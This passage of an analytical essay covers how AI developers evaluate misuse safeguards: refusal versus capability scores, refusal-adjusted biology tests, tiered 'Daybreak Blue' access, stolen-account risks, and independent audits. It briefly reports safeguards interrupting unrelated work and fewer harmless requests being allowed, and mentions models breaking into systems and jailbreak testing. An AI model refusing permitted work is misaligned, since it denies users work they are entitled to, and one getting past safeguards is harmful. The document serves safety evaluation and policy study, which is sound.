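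OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on capability alone would have made them look equally risky. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, so a report on refusals alone would have grouped it with o1. But Gemini answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly, so a successful jailbreak of o1 would have exposed considerably more capability than one of Gemini.

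Astra's biology results show how safeguards can distort a capability test. OpenAI reports two scores for each of the four tests it uses for the High level. One is adjusted to count every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
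| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra scores below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it if they count as right. The higher score is an upper limit, because Astra might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. OpenAI's newer tests for the Critical level avoid this problem by including a helpful-only version.

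Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI has not named the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because other users' systems may still have the same flaws. It has shown its private biological scenarios to selected outside experts, who can check them without making them public. Publishing detailed blocking rates could also be dangerous, since attackers would learn which subjects have the weakest protection.

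These reasons apply less to overall results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of that model's safety documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same in several places. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* proposes that companies at least disclose whether a model passed a threshold they had set in advance. That would tell an attacker very little. Governments could receive the more sensitive results privately.

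### Varying safeguards by user

Safeguards that are the same for everyone have to be strict enough to stop criminals and loose enough for security workers to do their jobs. Tiered access lets a developer apply different safeguards to each group, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For Astra, OpenAI has standard safeguards, stricter ones for risky accounts, and a setting called Daybreak Blue for approved defenders.

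With standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that involve building a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figure rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. The programme still has limits. Astra fully completes only 3.5% of tasks in a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users.

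Tiering depends on the developer knowing who its users are. Suppose 9,980 defenders and 20 criminals with false identities or invented employers apply for access. A check that rejects 90% of the criminals and 10% of the defenders would admit two criminals and turn away 998 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 95% of the criminals and 30% of the defenders would admit one criminal and turn away 2,994 defenders.

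Stolen accounts could be a bigger problem than false applications. If criminals took over 0.5% of the roughly 9,000 honest accounts admitted by the looser check in a year, they would gain about 45 approved accounts, compared with the two they obtained through false applications. Each would be valuable, because Daybreak Blue completes demonstration exploits about 38 times as often as standard access. OpenAI requires individual users to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue, which makes theft harder but can't stop an approved employee from misusing their own access.

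Much of the harm from restricting access falls on the defenders who are turned away. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and restricts access in places it considers high-risk, so a hospital there may have to defend itself without tools available to hospitals elsewhere. Small organisations may also find it harder to prove that their security work is legitimate. OpenAI's biology programme is for vetted organisations, which would exclude a researcher working alone.

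Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt even work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's interface for software developers stops.

Tiering also complicates the estimate of residual risk, because a test on an ordinary account is weak evidence of what a thief could do with an approved one. The developer needs a separate estimate for each tier, including how many accounts malicious users are likely to obtain.

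### When developers grade their own safeguards

Developers decide whether their own safeguards are good enough, and a favourable decision lets them sell the model. A delay costs money and may let a competitor get ahead. This pressure can affect the result even when everyone is honest, because if the evidence is ambiguous and the standard is "sufficiently minimized", developers can sincerely interpret the evidence too optimistically.

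The problem gets worse as models become too capable for the tests to measure. *Section 2* notes that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of Anthropic's evaluations, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low relied partly on judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. A bad process can produce several correct decisions, particularly while models are not yet very dangerous.

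OpenAI's delays to Astra are some evidence that developers will sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure. The company held back parts of the model's development for several weeks, and it estimates that its expanded internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the workloads it covers. But the delays came after its models had broken into Hugging Face, when regulators and the public were watching closely. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if only its own staff knew about a problem.

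Testing by outsiders is the most common response to this objection. SecureBio found that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra with refusal training alone scored 99.8% for safety on severe biology requests and 97% on those with both good and harmful uses. The gap shows how much a reported result can depend on who chooses the questions, but it does not show that OpenAI's figures are wrong, because the tests used different requests and scoring. SecureBio also found that the share of harmless requests Astra allowed had fallen from 99% to 95.3%, a drop that a developer might prefer not to emphasise.

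Outside testers are not fully independent if the developer chooses them, pays them and defines success. The four organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra regularly test for OpenAI and may want to be hired for the next launch. Even when outsiders find a serious problem, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, the developer decides what to do about it.

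Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving them the model without its safeguards, under strict security, so they can check the company's claims about both capability and protection. But governments have their own interests, including using the models or helping domestic companies, and access alone does not give them authority to block a release.

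A legal duty to undergo audits would go further by requiring an independent auditor to inspect the release decision. The auditor could check that the safeguards in use match the ones the developer tested, that nobody left out unfavourable results, and that the developer followed its own framework. These checks would catch carelessness and some dishonesty, but they would not establish that the risk is low, because a developer can follow a vague framework and still release a dangerous model.

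An audit could test the judgement itself only if the developer wrote down its estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of getting past the safeguards and the likely damage, along with the risk it is willing to accept. The law could require this before the developer sees the safeguard results. Otherwise, a developer with disappointing results could lower its risk estimate to an acceptable level by assuming fewer attackers.
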